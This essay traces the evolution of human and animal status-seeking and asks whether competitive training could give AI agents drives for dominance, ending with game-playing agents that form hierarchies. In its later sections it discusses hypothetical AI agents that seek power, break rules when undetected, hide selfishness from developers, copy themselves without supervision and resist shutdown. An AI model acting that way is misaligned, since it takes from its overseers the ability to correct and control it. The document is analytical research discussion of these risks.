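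This theory directly explains the behaviour of the admirers, but explaining the desire to be admired takes a second step. Once people defer to the skilled, anyone who enjoys receiving deference has a reason to become skilled and to let others watch. The admired person does not need to frighten or defeat anybody.

In a 2013 study, Joey Cheng, Jessica Tracy and colleagues tested whether dominance and prestige both bring influence. About 190 students ranked items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon, first alone and then in small groups of same-sex strangers. The researchers measured each student's influence by how closely the group's ranking matched the student's initial one, and by the judgements of group members and outside observers. Students whom their peers rated as dominant had more influence, and so did those rated as prestigious. Popularity doesn't explain both effects, because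 the dominant students were not well liked, although the prestigious ones were. In a second experiment, eye tracking showed that people watching clips of the groups looked longer at dominant and prestigious members than at others.

These findings support two routes to influence, but the groups met only briefly and nobody had any real way to coerce the others. Anderson and colleagues say that the effectiveness of dominance is hotly debated, and they cite several experiments that found no benefit. They also describe research in which overconfident people seemed more competent than they were and gained status as a result. Some of the influence that researchers attribute to dominance may therefore be prestige gained through a confident manner. Dominance and prestige are even harder to separate outside the laboratory because, as von Rueden and Jaeggi point out, a large man may be both frightening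 to his rivals and valuable to his allies.

### How far rank reflects the individual

An animal may rank at the top of a hierarchy because it is stronger or more ambitious than the rest, or because of how its early encounters happened to go. Chase, Tovey and colleagues (2002) separated these explanations experimentally in *Individual differences versus social dynamics in the formation of animal dominance hierarchies*. They put cichlid fish together in groups of four, let each group establish a hierarchy, then kept the fish apart for two weeks so that they would forget one another. When the researchers reassembled the groups, the same order returned in only about a quarter of them.

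Four fish can form 24 different orders, so chance alone would have restored the original about 4% of the time. The fish therefore differed in ways that affected their rank. But in most groups at least two fish changed places, so these differences did not determine rank on their own. A fish may have grown or weakened during the separation, which would make fixed traits look less important than they are. Chase and colleagues conclude that individual differences matter but that interaction within the group is needed to explain why orderly hierarchies are so common. A bystander effect like the one Johnstone modelled could contribute, since a fish that sees another lose may be more willing to challenge it.

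High rank is therefore a poor measure of how much an animal wants it. The result also limits selection, because if luck decides many positions, the offspring of top-ranking animals inherit less of what put their parents there.

### Foragers who resist being dominated

The best-known evidence that humans are not simply hierarchical by nature comes from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he argued that many forager bands are egalitarian because their members work to keep them that way. When someone tries to give orders or take more than a fair share, the others ridicule and disobey him, and if that fails they may expel or even kill him. Among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, people belittle a successful hunter's kill to stop him from thinking himself superior. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the followers jointly dominate anyone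 who tries to dominate them.

Boehm thought that these foragers still desired dominance, and that they needed constant vigilance because some people kept trying to dominate the others. His evidence counts more strongly against the view that such desires inevitably produce hierarchy than against the view that people have them. It also suggests a motive that discussions of status often neglect, a dislike of being dominated. Someone might join an alliance against a bully without wanting to replace him.

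Equality may have causes other than levelling. Von Rueden and Jaeggi also mention people's freedom to leave a band and their dependence on each other for food, either of which would weaken a bully's position. In Gavrilets and colleagues' coalition model, alliances produce equality without anyone valuing it. High standing still had benefits despite this equality, since good hunters in forager societies attract more allies and more fertile wives. A man in such a society may do well by becoming admired for his hunting but badly by giving orders, which favours seeking prestige over dominance.

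The primatologist Richard Wrangham has proposed that resistance to bullies changed human nature. According to his self-domestication hypothesis, language allowed men to plan how to kill violent members of their groups, and over at least 300,000 years these killings selected against reactive aggression, the hot-tempered response to a threat or insult. Wrangham compares the result to the taming of animals, and notes that modern humans, like many domesticated species, have shorter faces and smaller teeth than their ancestors.

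The anatomical evidence is open to dispute. Researchers in Siberia bred foxes for tameness and got animals with floppy ears and piebald coats, which seemed to show that such features come with docility. But in 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that the founding population came from Canadian fur farms, where some of these features already existed. Changes in human faces and teeth might also have other causes, such as cooked food. Nobody can count how many men prehistoric groups executed, or how many children those men would otherwise have had.

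Even if Wrangham is right, his hypothesis doesn't imply that people lost the desire for power. He distinguishes reactive aggression from proactive aggression, which is planned, as the executions were. A man who flew into rages would have been in danger, but one who patiently built a coalition against his rivals might have prospered. The hypothesis therefore predicts less bullying by individuals and perhaps more skill at politics.

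### Steady selection or a rare strategy

The evidence so far looks like directional selection, which pushes a trait the same way whether it is rare or common. *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* pooled 96 studies with 177,044 participants, and its results also seem to fit this pattern. Of six masculine traits, strength was the strongest predictor of mating success and the only one that consistently predicted both mating and reproduction.

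But frequency-dependent selection can produce the same correlations, because competition for rank can keep favouring strength even as everyone becomes stronger. To detect frequency dependence, researchers would have to compare groups where a trait is rare with groups where it is common, as Berejikian and colleagues did with salmon. None of these human meta-analyses makes that comparison.

Psychopathy is the human case that researchers most often explain by frequency dependence. Its traits include callousness, deceit, impulsivity and a lack of remorse. The psychologist Linda Mealey argued in the 1990s that psychopaths succeed by exploiting a mostly cooperative population. On her account, the strategy works while psychopaths are rare and trusting victims are plentiful, but stops working as psychopaths become common, because people grow wary and psychopaths meet one another more often.

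*Is it good to be bad?* (Ene, Wong and Salali, 2022) sets out evidence that psychopathy may be an evolved strategy. About 1–3% of people qualify for a diagnosis, which fits a strategy that works only when few people use it. People with psychopathic traits are more willing to deceive, better at appearing genuine while doing so, and less cooperative in experimental games. Genetic differences account for an estimated 40–60% of the variation in psychopathy, so natural selection could act on it.

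None of this evidence is specific to frequency dependence. A harmful condition would also be rare, and moderate heritability is not distinctive either, since Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro report figures of up to 45% for personality disorders in general. Psychopathy's rarity also depends partly on where clinicians set the diagnostic threshold. They score 20 traits for a maximum of 40 points and usually diagnose psychopathy at 30, but some countries use 25. People below either threshold have the same traits to lesser degrees.

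Ene and colleagues consider this continuum a serious objection to the theory, which usually assumes that psychopaths are a distinct class, like the sneaker males of some fish. They also emphasise upbringing. A study of 561 adoptive families found that callous traits in toddlers were associated with antisocial behaviour in their biological mothers, who had not raised them. Praise and encouragement from the adoptive mother reduced this inherited risk, which makes a fixed genetic strategy less likely.

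These objections refute the version with two separate types more clearly than they refute frequency dependence itself. In the Hawk–Dove game, a population can be stable when every animal escalates some of the time, and most people might likewise exploit others occasionally. But this revised theory no longer predicts that a small minority of people will be psychopaths, so the existence of that minority, which had seemed to be the theory's best evidence, no longer supports it.

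It also remains unclear whether psychopathy increases reproductive success. Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro cite evidence that psychopathic traits lead to more sexual partners, but poor parenting may cancel this advantage, and contraception has weakened the link between having more partners and having more children. Without a reliable estimate of psychopaths' average reproductive success, nobody can say whether it falls as psychopathy becomes more common.

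Even a successful theory of psychopathy would not explain the status motive. Selection that keeps a rare strategy rare explains differences between people, but Anderson and colleagues describe a motive that nearly everyone has. A shared motive fits the social-selection account better. Von Rueden and Jaeggi also mention the possibility that people inherit similar dispositions that adjust to their own strength or intelligence. A weak man and a strong man could then want status equally but pursue it very differently.

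### Wanted for itself or for its rewards

Anderson and colleagues say people want status as an end in itself, but their evidence mostly addresses only one alternative, that people want status in order to be liked and accepted. This alternative seems wrong, because status still predicts wellbeing when researchers control for acceptance, and people boast or refuse to ask for help even though this can make them less likeable. The review does not control in the same way for the money, influence and privileges that status brings, so the evidence is also consistent with people wanting respect only for these benefits.

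Similarly, choices between income distributions don't show that people value relative position for its own sake, because relative position can be useful. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway found that many people would accept less of something to have more of it than others. The preference was strong for attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and weakest for holidays. But the most attractive person in a town has better prospects of finding a partner, and the employee with the most praise is likely to be promoted first.

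Violence over minor disputes looks more like a drive. In a study of killings in Detroit, Margo Wilson and Martin Daly found that fatal conflicts between men typically began over something trivial, such as whose turn it was at a pool table. But where the police offer little protection, a man who backs down in public may invite further attacks. His anger could come from that danger, or from a desire for respect that would persist without it. People behave more aggressively when others are watching, but this fits both explanations, because a man needs an audience to gain respect whether he wants it for protection or for its own sake.

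The most telling experiment in the review is by Bernardo Huberman, Christoph Loch and Ayse Önçüler. Participants in five countries gave up some chance of earning money to win applause, though how much they gave up varied between countries. Because the applause brought no material benefit, this comes close to the persistence test. However, the participants may have been following a habit from ordinary life, where public recognition usually does bring benefits. Repeating the experiment until they had learned that applause led to nothing would help to test this.

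In industrial societies, the link between men's wealth and fertility is modest, and it arises largely because poorer men are more often childless. People still seek status, which suggests that they don't seek it as a calculated way to have children. But status still brings most people comfort, security and influence, so this doesn't show that they would want it without those benefits.

### The case of the orangutan

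Yann LeCun has used orangutans to argue that the drive to dominate comes from social life and not from intelligence. He reasons that orangutans are clever but largely solitary, so a desire for dominance would be useless to them and they don't have one. Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro make the related claim that researchers have found dominance systems only in species that live in groups.

Male orangutans in the wild do not fit this description well. Fully developed males have large cheek pads and a throat sac, and they make long calls that carry through the forest. Other males often move away when they hear one. When two fully developed males meet near a fertile female, they may fight savagely, and many have scars or broken fingers. Other adult males remain smaller for years, without cheek pads, and seek matings while avoiding the larger males. At Camp Leakey in Borneo, genetic tests showed that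 one male, Kusasi, fathered most of the infants conceived while he was dominant.

Orangutans thus have dominance in the behavioural sense. It is harder to say whether they have a motive to dominate, since a male might fight only for access to a female, not for rank. But the same doubt applies to chimpanzees and hens. LeCun's example would work only if orangutans showed no signs of dominance, but they show many.

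A narrower version of his claim is more defensible. Orangutans don't live in stable groups with a shared hierarchy, and males don't form the lasting political alliances seen among chimpanzees. They may well lack a desire for allies or for a group's good opinion. But competition for mates was apparently enough to produce intimidation and violent rivalry among them, even though they spend most of their lives apart.

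## Arguments over whether the evolutionary story carries over to trained agents

The orangutan is one illustration in a longer argument that machines won't want to dominate anyone. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, gave a version of it when the website Edge asked scientists what they thought about thinking machines. LeCun and Zador made much the same case in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. Their reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

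1. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and does not supply the goal.
2. In humans, natural selection supplied the wish to dominate.
3. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection.
4. So AI systems will not wish to dominate unless someone gives them that wish.

In defence of the first premise, Pinker writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". LeCun and Zador compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights without making it want to fight. They also point out that female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. They acknowledge that male orangutans also fight over females.

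The elephants support the first premise if males and females are about equally intelligent. But they also suggest that the wish to dominate depends on the contests an animal faces. LeCun and Zador attribute this wish to testosterone. Testosterone may be how male elephants become aggressive, but selection favoured aggressive males because fighting won them mates. If the wish to dominate comes from contests, the argument is least reassuring about AI systems that learn through contests.

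The inventor Daniel Hillis (2015) rejected the first premise in *I Think, Therefore AI*, his answer to the same Edge question. He expected thinking machines to be "ambitious, hungry for power", because he thought it was in the nature of intelligence to grow. This is a weak reason to expect a drive for dominance, since a mind can expand its knowledge without wanting to rule over anyone.

The larger problem is that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Even if natural selection gave humans the wish to dominate, other processes might produce it too. LeCun and Zador fill this gap by assuming that intelligence will serve "whatever goals we set for it". In a later tweet, LeCun suggested that developers would design AI to be like a brilliant staff member with no desire to be the boss. Both remarks depend on developers being able to choose what a system wants. Pinker adds that AI was progressing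 slowly enough for engineers to build in safeguards. It has advanced much faster since then, but that doesn't affect the evolutionary argument.

### Power as a means

The usual reply to Pinker and LeCun is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which implies that an agent with no drive to dominate might still seek power as a means to other goals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) makes the idea precise by defining power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. In Atari games, for example, staying alive helps both an agent whose goal is to finish the game and one whose only goal is to see new things.

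*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines power more simply. One choice gives an agent more power than another if it leaves open every option the other does, plus at least one more. The paper shows that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to make the choice that gives it more power, but isn't certain to.

Suppose one door leads to a choice between outcomes A and B, and another to a choice between A, B and C. An agent that ranks the outcomes at random, and flips a coin when it has no preference between the doors, will choose the second door two times in three. It always chooses that door if C is its favourite, and half the time otherwise. If the first door led to one outcome and the second to that outcome and 99 others, the figure would be 99.5%. If the first led to 99 outcomes and the second to those and one more, it would be only 50.5%. The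 tendency to choose the option with more power, meaning more available outcomes, can therefore be overwhelming or negligible, depending on what share of the outcomes only that option offers.

Trained agents don't have random goals, and some goals make extra power useless. Still, the result shows that an agent might seek power without any evolutionary history. It doesn't show that the agent would have a drive for power, because such an agent has no reason to seek power once power stops helping it reach its goals.

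These results concern one agent acting alone. Jacob Stavrianos, in a project that the AI researcher Alex Turner mentored, extended the definition to games with several players. A player's power is the most reward it could expect given what the others are doing, averaged over the goals it might have:

- power of player *i* = average over goals *t* of max<sub>*a*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*, *a*)

Here *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*, *a*) is player *i*'s expected reward if it has goal *t* and takes action *a* while the others keep to their strategies.

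Stavrianos then considers constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, *c* (zero-sum games are the case where *c* is zero). He proves that the players' powers add up to at least *c*, and to exactly *c* only when every player is responding as well as possible to the others. Each player's power is at least the reward it currently expects, because it could keep its current strategy, and those expected rewards add up to *c*. The powers exceed that total only if some player could do better by changing strategy.

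For example, two players each show one side of a coin. The first gets a point if the sides match and the second gets it if they differ, so *c* is 1. If both always show heads, each has a power of 1, since the first wins by continuing to show heads and the second could win by switching to tails. Their powers add up to 2, although there is only one point to win. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than half a point whatever it does, so their powers add up to 1.

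Power becomes scarcer as the players improve, because they stop making mistakes that others could exploit. Stavrianos suspects that the opposite holds when all players want the same thing, and that their total power is then as high as it could be. A follow-up, *Game-theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, presents the hypothesis that these are the two extremes of a general relationship between how well players' goals agree and how scarce power is.

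The theorem gives no reason to expect that agents will want power. Under this definition, a chess program that corrects its mistakes reduces its opponent's power, even if it has no goals. Like dominance in a pecking order, power describes the players' situation, not their motives. Disempowering a rival in a constant-sum game is very poor evidence of a drive, because playing well has the same effect.

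Turner later added a warning to the post. He now thinks it is a mistake to treat a reward function, the rule that determines how much reward each outcome earns, as specifying an agent's goal. In his view, reward strengthens whatever processes inside the agent led to the rewarded behaviour. An agent trained to win might therefore come to want victory, or something that usually accompanied victory, such as a cornered opponent, or it might just acquire effective habits. LeCun and Zador's argument seems to require that developers can set a system's goals simply by choosing what to reward, which is false if Turner is right.

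### Competition in training

In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most intellectual work), Ngo suggests instead that competition during training could produce dangerous motives. On this account, competition with other humans drove the evolution of deception, manipulation and hunger for power, and AI systems that compete in training might develop these traits too, while systems trained only to answer questions would be safer. If so, the third premise of the reassuring argument is true but irrelevant, because the danger comes from competition and not from biological reproduction.

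Ngo also explains that developers might train AI through competition because opponents improve together, which provides a steady supply of challenges at about the right difficulty. This was crucial in training OpenAI Five and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. He thinks it may also have been important in the evolution of human intelligence.

The same feature makes the results hard to control. Agents that train together may learn skills for dealing with each other that have little to do with their task. Ngo compares this to human language, which developed because it indirectly helped people reproduce, even though evolution selected only for reproductive success. Similarly, a developer could reward something harmless and still get agents that are good at intimidation. Ngo worries that later training on useful work might not remove motives acquired during long competition. He presents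 his eight claims as worth investigating and says he doesn't believe that all of them are true as stated.

A reader objected under the post that social life produced honesty as well as deception, so training among others might produce either. Another reader replied that honesty evolved because groups benefited when their members could make believable commitments, or when lying hurt the liar. Agents that train together might face similar pressures, but this reader thought the conditions for cooperation were fragile. A single system that learns by pleasing human judges wouldn't face those pressures.

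The biologist J. B. S. Haldane illustrated how kinship can favour helping by imagining a rare gene that makes people jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one in ten risk of drowning themselves. If the child is their own, it has an even chance of carrying the gene, so on average these rescues save five copies of the gene for each one lost. The gene spreads because the rescued children can pass it on. Copies of an AI system are more alike than any parent and child, but self-play usually credits an action only with the reward of the copy that took it. In a two-player zero-sum game, that reward falls whenever the other copy does well, so their similarity gives them no reason to help each other. They would have a reason if developers rewarded them as a team, or if they played a mixed-motive game often enough to return favours.

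The objection shows that competition alone doesn't determine what agents learn. An agent can gain from deception when its lies go unnoticed, but it may do better by being honest if liars lose partners. Among Boehm's foragers, for example, a man could gain more from being admired than from giving orders. Ngo's suggestion is plausible for games that reward deception and intimidation, and much less so for games in which other agents can detect and punish them.

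### Wild selection or domestication

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, denies the third premise. In 2023 he argued that AI systems are already subject to natural selection, which requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread more than others. AI systems vary, developers base new ones on old ones, and companies copy what succeeds.

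Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AI agents. He argues that businesses and armed forces will adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals, and will supervise those agents less and less. An agent that breaks the law when it can avoid getting caught has more options than one that always obeys it, so it will often get better results. Agents that are harder to switch off will also last longer. In his view, cooperation with humans might not prevent this, because an AI system gains little by returning favours once people have nothing useful to offer it.

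Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. A lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense. So even if he is right that competition favours selfish AI systems, those systems need not have a drive for power.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development may meet the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They point out that dog breeding meets the same conditions, since dogs vary, inherit their temperaments, and differ in how many puppies they have. Yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs, because when a dog attacks people, they often kill it or keep it from breeding. Hendrycks treats natural and artificial selection as equivalent, but Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference is crucial for predicting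 which traits will spread.

Under one definition, a population is domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates, while AI systems are still domesticated because people decide which ones to develop and release. AI development also differs from ordinary natural selection because companies borrow ideas from competitors, which mixes lines of descent, and because engineers can redesign a system instead of waiting for small variations to accumulate.

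Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Boudry and Friederich note that people have bred some dogs to be vicious, and that an army could similarly select AI systems for lethality. Competition between developers might also override their good intentions. But Boudry and Friederich argue that competition helped make flying safer, because passengers chose safe airlines and governments imposed rules. For example, Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy.

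The comparison with airlines has a weakness, though. An airline's customers share the danger because they are on the plane, whereas a company that buys an AI system to negotiate for it might be happy for the system to deceive the other side. Customers would then be selecting for deception, even though humans still controlled which systems got copied.

A capable system might also work out how developers choose between systems and hide its selfishness to avoid rejection. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would already have to be selfish to do this, so the scenario can't explain the origin of the selfishness. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks's gradual evolutionary story, but it wouldn't work against Ngo, who suggests that competitive training could provide the initial selfishness.

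A training tournament has features of both domestication and wild selection. The developer controls which agents get copied, just as a breeder of fighting dogs controls which dogs mate. But both may select the winners, and winning depends on what the other contestants do. The developer chooses the game and can refuse to release the result, but may have little idea which traits the game favours. A dog breeder can see which animals bite, but a developer who only checks how often an agent wins might mistake its intimidation of rivals for ordinary skill.

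Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems have "gone feral" by copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money. Many generations of this could produce agents that strive for dominance and resist being switched off. They illustrate this with a scenario from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots in a walled park fight for control of a factory and the winners build the next generation. However, they think highly intelligent systems would probably plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection.

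### How the mechanisms compare

Schaffer found that natural selection can favour spite in small populations because it acts on relative payoff. Gradient descent on an agent's own reward would make spiteful acts rarer in a group of any size, unless the rival's loss later benefited the agent. Ordinary training is therefore less likely than evolution to produce spite, except when developers choose a game that rewards it, such as a two-player zero-sum game.

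General motives may also be less necessary in training than in evolution. A general liking for rank might spare an animal from inheriting many separate rules, but a large neural network can store a vast number of specific responses, and gradient descent can adjust them directly. The network therefore needs a general motive less, at least when it trains on a single game. If the games keep changing, specific responses will often fail, and a general tendency to seek dominance over opponents could become easier to learn than separate responses for each game.

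The neuroscience of status points to another difference. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about AI safety, divides it into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex, acquires concepts and skills during a person's life. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits that produce innate drives, such as the one that makes eating pleasant when we are hungry. Byrnes considers these drives roughly equivalent to the reward function in reinforcement learning.

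In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes doubts that people have an innate drive to lead others. He instead proposes a drive to feel liked or admired, which leads people to seek prestige, and a drive to feel feared, which leads them to seek dominance. Both drives vary greatly in strength between people.

Byrnes suggests that the drive for admiration comes from a circuit that makes us feel good when someone we like feels good. This circuit responds strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is often thinking about us. If they are pleased then, they are probably pleased with us, so the circuit makes admiration rewarding. With people we hate, the same circuit works in reverse and produces spite. Byrnes calls these specific proposals speculative. In the discussion under *Social drives 2*, a follow-up from November 2025, he adds that as far as he knows, scientists haven't yet found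 the groups of neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy.

If Byrnes is broadly right, evolution shaped the human reward function, and each person then learns under it. In most competitive training, a developer writes the reward function and training changes only the policy. Training an agent to win therefore resembles a person's upbringing more than it resembles human evolution. This is a better argument for LeCun and Zador's conclusion than the one they gave, because natural selection changed the reward function, which most training leaves fixed.

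But an agent may still learn to seek things that its developers never chose to reward. Many reinforcement learning systems include a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. If cornering an opponent usually leads to victory, the estimate for cornered opponents rises, and training steers the agent towards cornering them. If cornering later stops leading to reward, the estimate will fall, but only while developers are still training the network. After that, the agent might keep cornering opponents for no benefit, which would look like a drive but might be only a rigid habit. The gate in the apple-gathering example was meant to distinguish these possibilities.

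*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues that natural selection was remarkably successful at making many humans care about status, even though status is abstract and looks different in every society. The post is responding to the common claim that selection failed to make humans care about reproduction. Its argument suggests that an optimisation process can instil the pursuit of something nobody has defined precisely, which is a reason not to dismiss the possibility of a learned drive for status. The apparent success may be partly an illusion, since "status" is vague enough to cover much human behaviour. And if Byrnes is right, evolution instilled the drive by building suitable rewards into the brain, which ordinary training doesn't do.

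The social settings differ as well. Human ancestors spent years among the same people, so a person's reputation affected how others treated them. Alliances in Gavrilets and colleagues' model also depend on animals remembering who helped whom, and Byrnes's friend-or-enemy setting would require people to tell individuals apart. In self-play, an agent often faces an unnamed copy of itself and remembers nothing from earlier games. Such an agent may learn to be aggressive, but it can't learn to defend its reputation because it doesn't have one.

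Training against copies of itself also leaves an agent poorly prepared for other agents. MacQueen and Wright warn in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) that the agents a system meets after self-play may behave very differently from the copies it trained against. If a trained agent bullies humans or unfamiliar AI systems, it may be treating them as it learned to treat its copies. That could be harmful, but it would come from a mistaken expectation rather than a desire for rank.

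### When the analogy should hold best

The comparison with human evolution should be most informative when competitive training meets five conditions:

- Agents can recognise particular rivals and remember past encounters. Winning can then make a rival yield next time, and a reputation becomes worth having.
- Reward depends on rank. If agents earn reward for their own total, holding others back is worthwhile only when it increases that total.
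- Agents can form alliances. Being trusted or admired then becomes useful, so training could favour something like prestige-seeking as well as intimidation.
- The settings vary, but high rank helps in most of them. A general tendency to seek rank would then be more useful than tricks suited to one game.
- Selection acts on the reward function itself. Agents would inherit what they find rewarding, with some variation, and the more successful ones would get copied more often.

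The last condition matters most for drives. Suppose some agents receive a small internal reward whenever a rival yields to them, as well as a reward for gathering food. If this leads them to gather more food in the long run, selection will spread the internal reward. An agent that inherits it will find a rival's submission rewarding even where food is unlimited. It could keep learning there without losing its interest in rank, because the internal reward would keep reinforcing that interest, which would not happen in an agent rewarded only for food.

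Meeting the other four conditions might be enough to produce agents that pursue status skilfully in many settings, but it would not ensure that they kept pursuing it once doing so no longer benefited them. Even meeting all five would not make dominance inevitable, since allies might punish bullies and developers might reject agents that threaten others.

Chess self-play meets only one of the five conditions, that reward depends on rank, because a player is rewarded for finishing ahead of its opponent. A league of agents with lasting identities, shifting alliances and many different games could meet four. To meet the remaining one, its developers would also have to let the agents' reward functions evolve.

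## Experiments with game-playing agents whose reward is fixed

Artificial agents can form a pecking order even when nothing rewards them for rank. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained groups of six agents on Chicken, which has the same structure as the Hawk–Dove game. In each episode a program divided the six into random pairs, and each pair played one round, with both agents choosing hawk or dove at the same time. The payoffs were:

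| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk earns | −10 | 5 |
| A dove earns | −2 | 0 |

Each agent saw only its opponent's number and kept no record of past rounds. It had its own neural network, which training adjusted after every 512 episodes to raise that agent's score. Anything it learned about a particular opponent therefore had to be stored in the network.

Rachum and colleagues trained 300 of these groups. They counted one agent as dominant over another if, when the two met, it played hawk more often by over 55 percentage points. The groups settled into 248 different hierarchies, none of which appeared in more than three groups. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. The rest were straight rankings from first to sixth.

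An agent's place in the ranking seems to have been a matter of chance. Six agents can form 720 linear rankings. If each cyclic hierarchy appeared in only one group, the other 283 groups produced 231 different linear rankings, close to the roughly 234 expected from 283 random draws. The cichlid fish that Chase and colleagues studied, by contrast, differed in ways that affected their rank.

### Why ranks form without a wish for rank

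The payoffs are enough to explain the result. Suppose agents can't tell their opponents apart, and all of them play hawk with the same probability *p*. Their average earnings per round are:

- from playing hawk: −10*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 15*p*
- from playing dove: −2*p*

The two are equal when *p* is 5/13, or about 38%. Each agent then averages −0.77, because two hawks meet in about 15% of rounds and lose 10 each.

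A pair with a settled relationship does much better. The dominant agent earns 5 and the subordinate loses 2, an average of 1.5 each. The subordinate keeps playing dove because it would lose 10 if it also played hawk. The dominant agent keeps playing hawk because it would earn nothing if it also played dove. The relationship therefore lasts even if neither agent represents rank.

Learning can turn a small accidental difference into such a relationship. Suppose A and B each start out playing hawk against the other 38% of the time, and A drifts up to 45%. B now averages −1.75 from playing hawk and −0.9 from playing dove, so training makes it play dove more often. Once B plays hawk only 30% of the time, A averages 0.5 from playing hawk and −0.6 from playing dove, so training makes it play hawk more often. These changes reinforce each other until A nearly always plays hawk and B nearly always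 plays dove.

Not every agent benefits. In a straight ranking of six, the top agent averages 5 per round and the bottom one −2, which is worse than the −0.77 it would average if everyone mixed at random. It can't escape by fighting, because the five others all play hawk against it. (The agent just above it averages −0.6, so it does slightly better than under random mixing.)

Rachum and colleagues hope that hierarchies could help artificial agents coordinate, as they help animals avoid injury. In this game, the benefit depends on the payoffs the researchers chose. A hawk and a dove earn a total of 3, while two doves earn nothing, so an unequal pair earns more than a peaceful one. If two doves earned 2 each, the same rankings would still be stable, but the hierarchy would lower the group's total reward because a peaceful pair would earn 4.

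The explanation also requires agents to recognise one another, since an agent in the middle of a ranking must play hawk against some opponents and dove against others. To test this, the researchers sometimes replaced the opponent's number with a random one. They tried eleven levels of accuracy, from no information to perfect recognition, with ten groups at each level. The more accurately agents could identify their opponents, the more one-sided their relationships became.

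If the agents could not recognize one another, these payoffs would still allow a cruder division, in which two agents play hawk against everyone and four play dove. The two hawks would fight whenever they met, and no dove would yield to another, so the agents would not form a full ranking.

Cycles were scarce, but about 98% of hierarchies would have contained one if a separate coin toss had settled each of the 15 relationships in a group. An agent's relationships must therefore influence one another, probably because each agent uses one network for all its opponents. An adjustment that makes it play hawk against one opponent tends to make it play hawk against the rest. Biologists have observed a similar "winner effect" in animals, in which an animal that has just won a fight is more likely to win the next one. The spread of hawkish play from one opponent to another is the closest the Chicken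 agents come to a general disposition, though it covers only five opponents in one game.

### Passing a hierarchy to untrained agents

A hierarchy can outlast most of its original members. Rachum and colleagues kept a few agents from a trained group and replaced the rest with untrained newcomers, each of which took the number of the agent it replaced. They then trained the newcomers and checked whether their relationships with one another matched those of the agents they had replaced. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median match was 80%. Chance would give 50%, because each relationship can go only one of two ways.

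Experienced agents don't have to teach anything for this to happen, because they have already learned to yield to some numbers and fight others. When they yield to a newcomer with a high-ranking number, it learns to play hawk, and probably plays hawk against other newcomers too. A newcomer with a low-ranking number keeps meeting hawks and learns to play dove.

For example, suppose the two experienced agents rank second and fourth. Both yield to the newcomer in first place, one yields to the newcomer in third, and neither yields to the newcomers in fifth and sixth. Only the relationship between the last two is left to chance. When the two experienced agents are placed at random, on average half of all pairs of newcomers have an experienced agent ranked between them. If those pairs always reproduced the old relationship and the rest did so half the time, the average match would be 75%, close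 to the reported median.

Rachum and colleagues describe the agents as enforcing their hierarchy, because a subordinate that plays hawk against its superior usually loses 10. The superior also loses 10, but it plays hawk because that opponent nearly always yields, not in order to punish it. The numbers work like the arbitrary conventions that Maynard Smith and Parker studied.

### The comparison with hens and mice

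The researchers compared their agents with 14 groups of four white Leghorn hens, which another team had watched for aggression over two days. In both the agent and hen groups, individuals tended to keep their positions, whether high or low. But the comparison used only the groups of agents whose hierarchies had no cycles. The researchers also made it by eye, between experiments with very different methods.

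They also compared 30 larger groups, of 12 agents each, with 20 groups of 12 male mice that another team had observed for 22 days. In both, cycles were least common at the top and bottom of the hierarchy. This similarity is not strong evidence of a shared mechanism, because many different processes would produce it. The top individual can only be in a cycle with those below it, while one in the middle can be in a cycle with neighbours on either side. The researchers also set the learning rate, which controls how much each round of training changes the network, at 15 times the rate in the main experiment to make the agents resemble the mice as closely as possible.

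In preliminary experiments, faster learning made hierarchies less stable, with agents holding a rank for a while and then moving to another. Animals change rank too, but this instability shows that the agents' ranks depend on the training algorithm's settings as well as on the game.

### What the Chicken agents would do elsewhere

All these measurements come from the game on which the agents trained, so they can't show that the agents pass the persistence test. That test would also be hard to run on them. If the developers stopped training and changed the payoffs so that hawks lost points against doves, the agents would keep playing hawk against the same opponents. But this would be rigidity, because their only input is a number and they couldn't detect the change.

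A better test would need agents with a memory of recent rounds, like those in the apple-gathering example. Until someone runs such a test, the simplest explanation of the Chicken hierarchy is that the agents learned complementary strategies.

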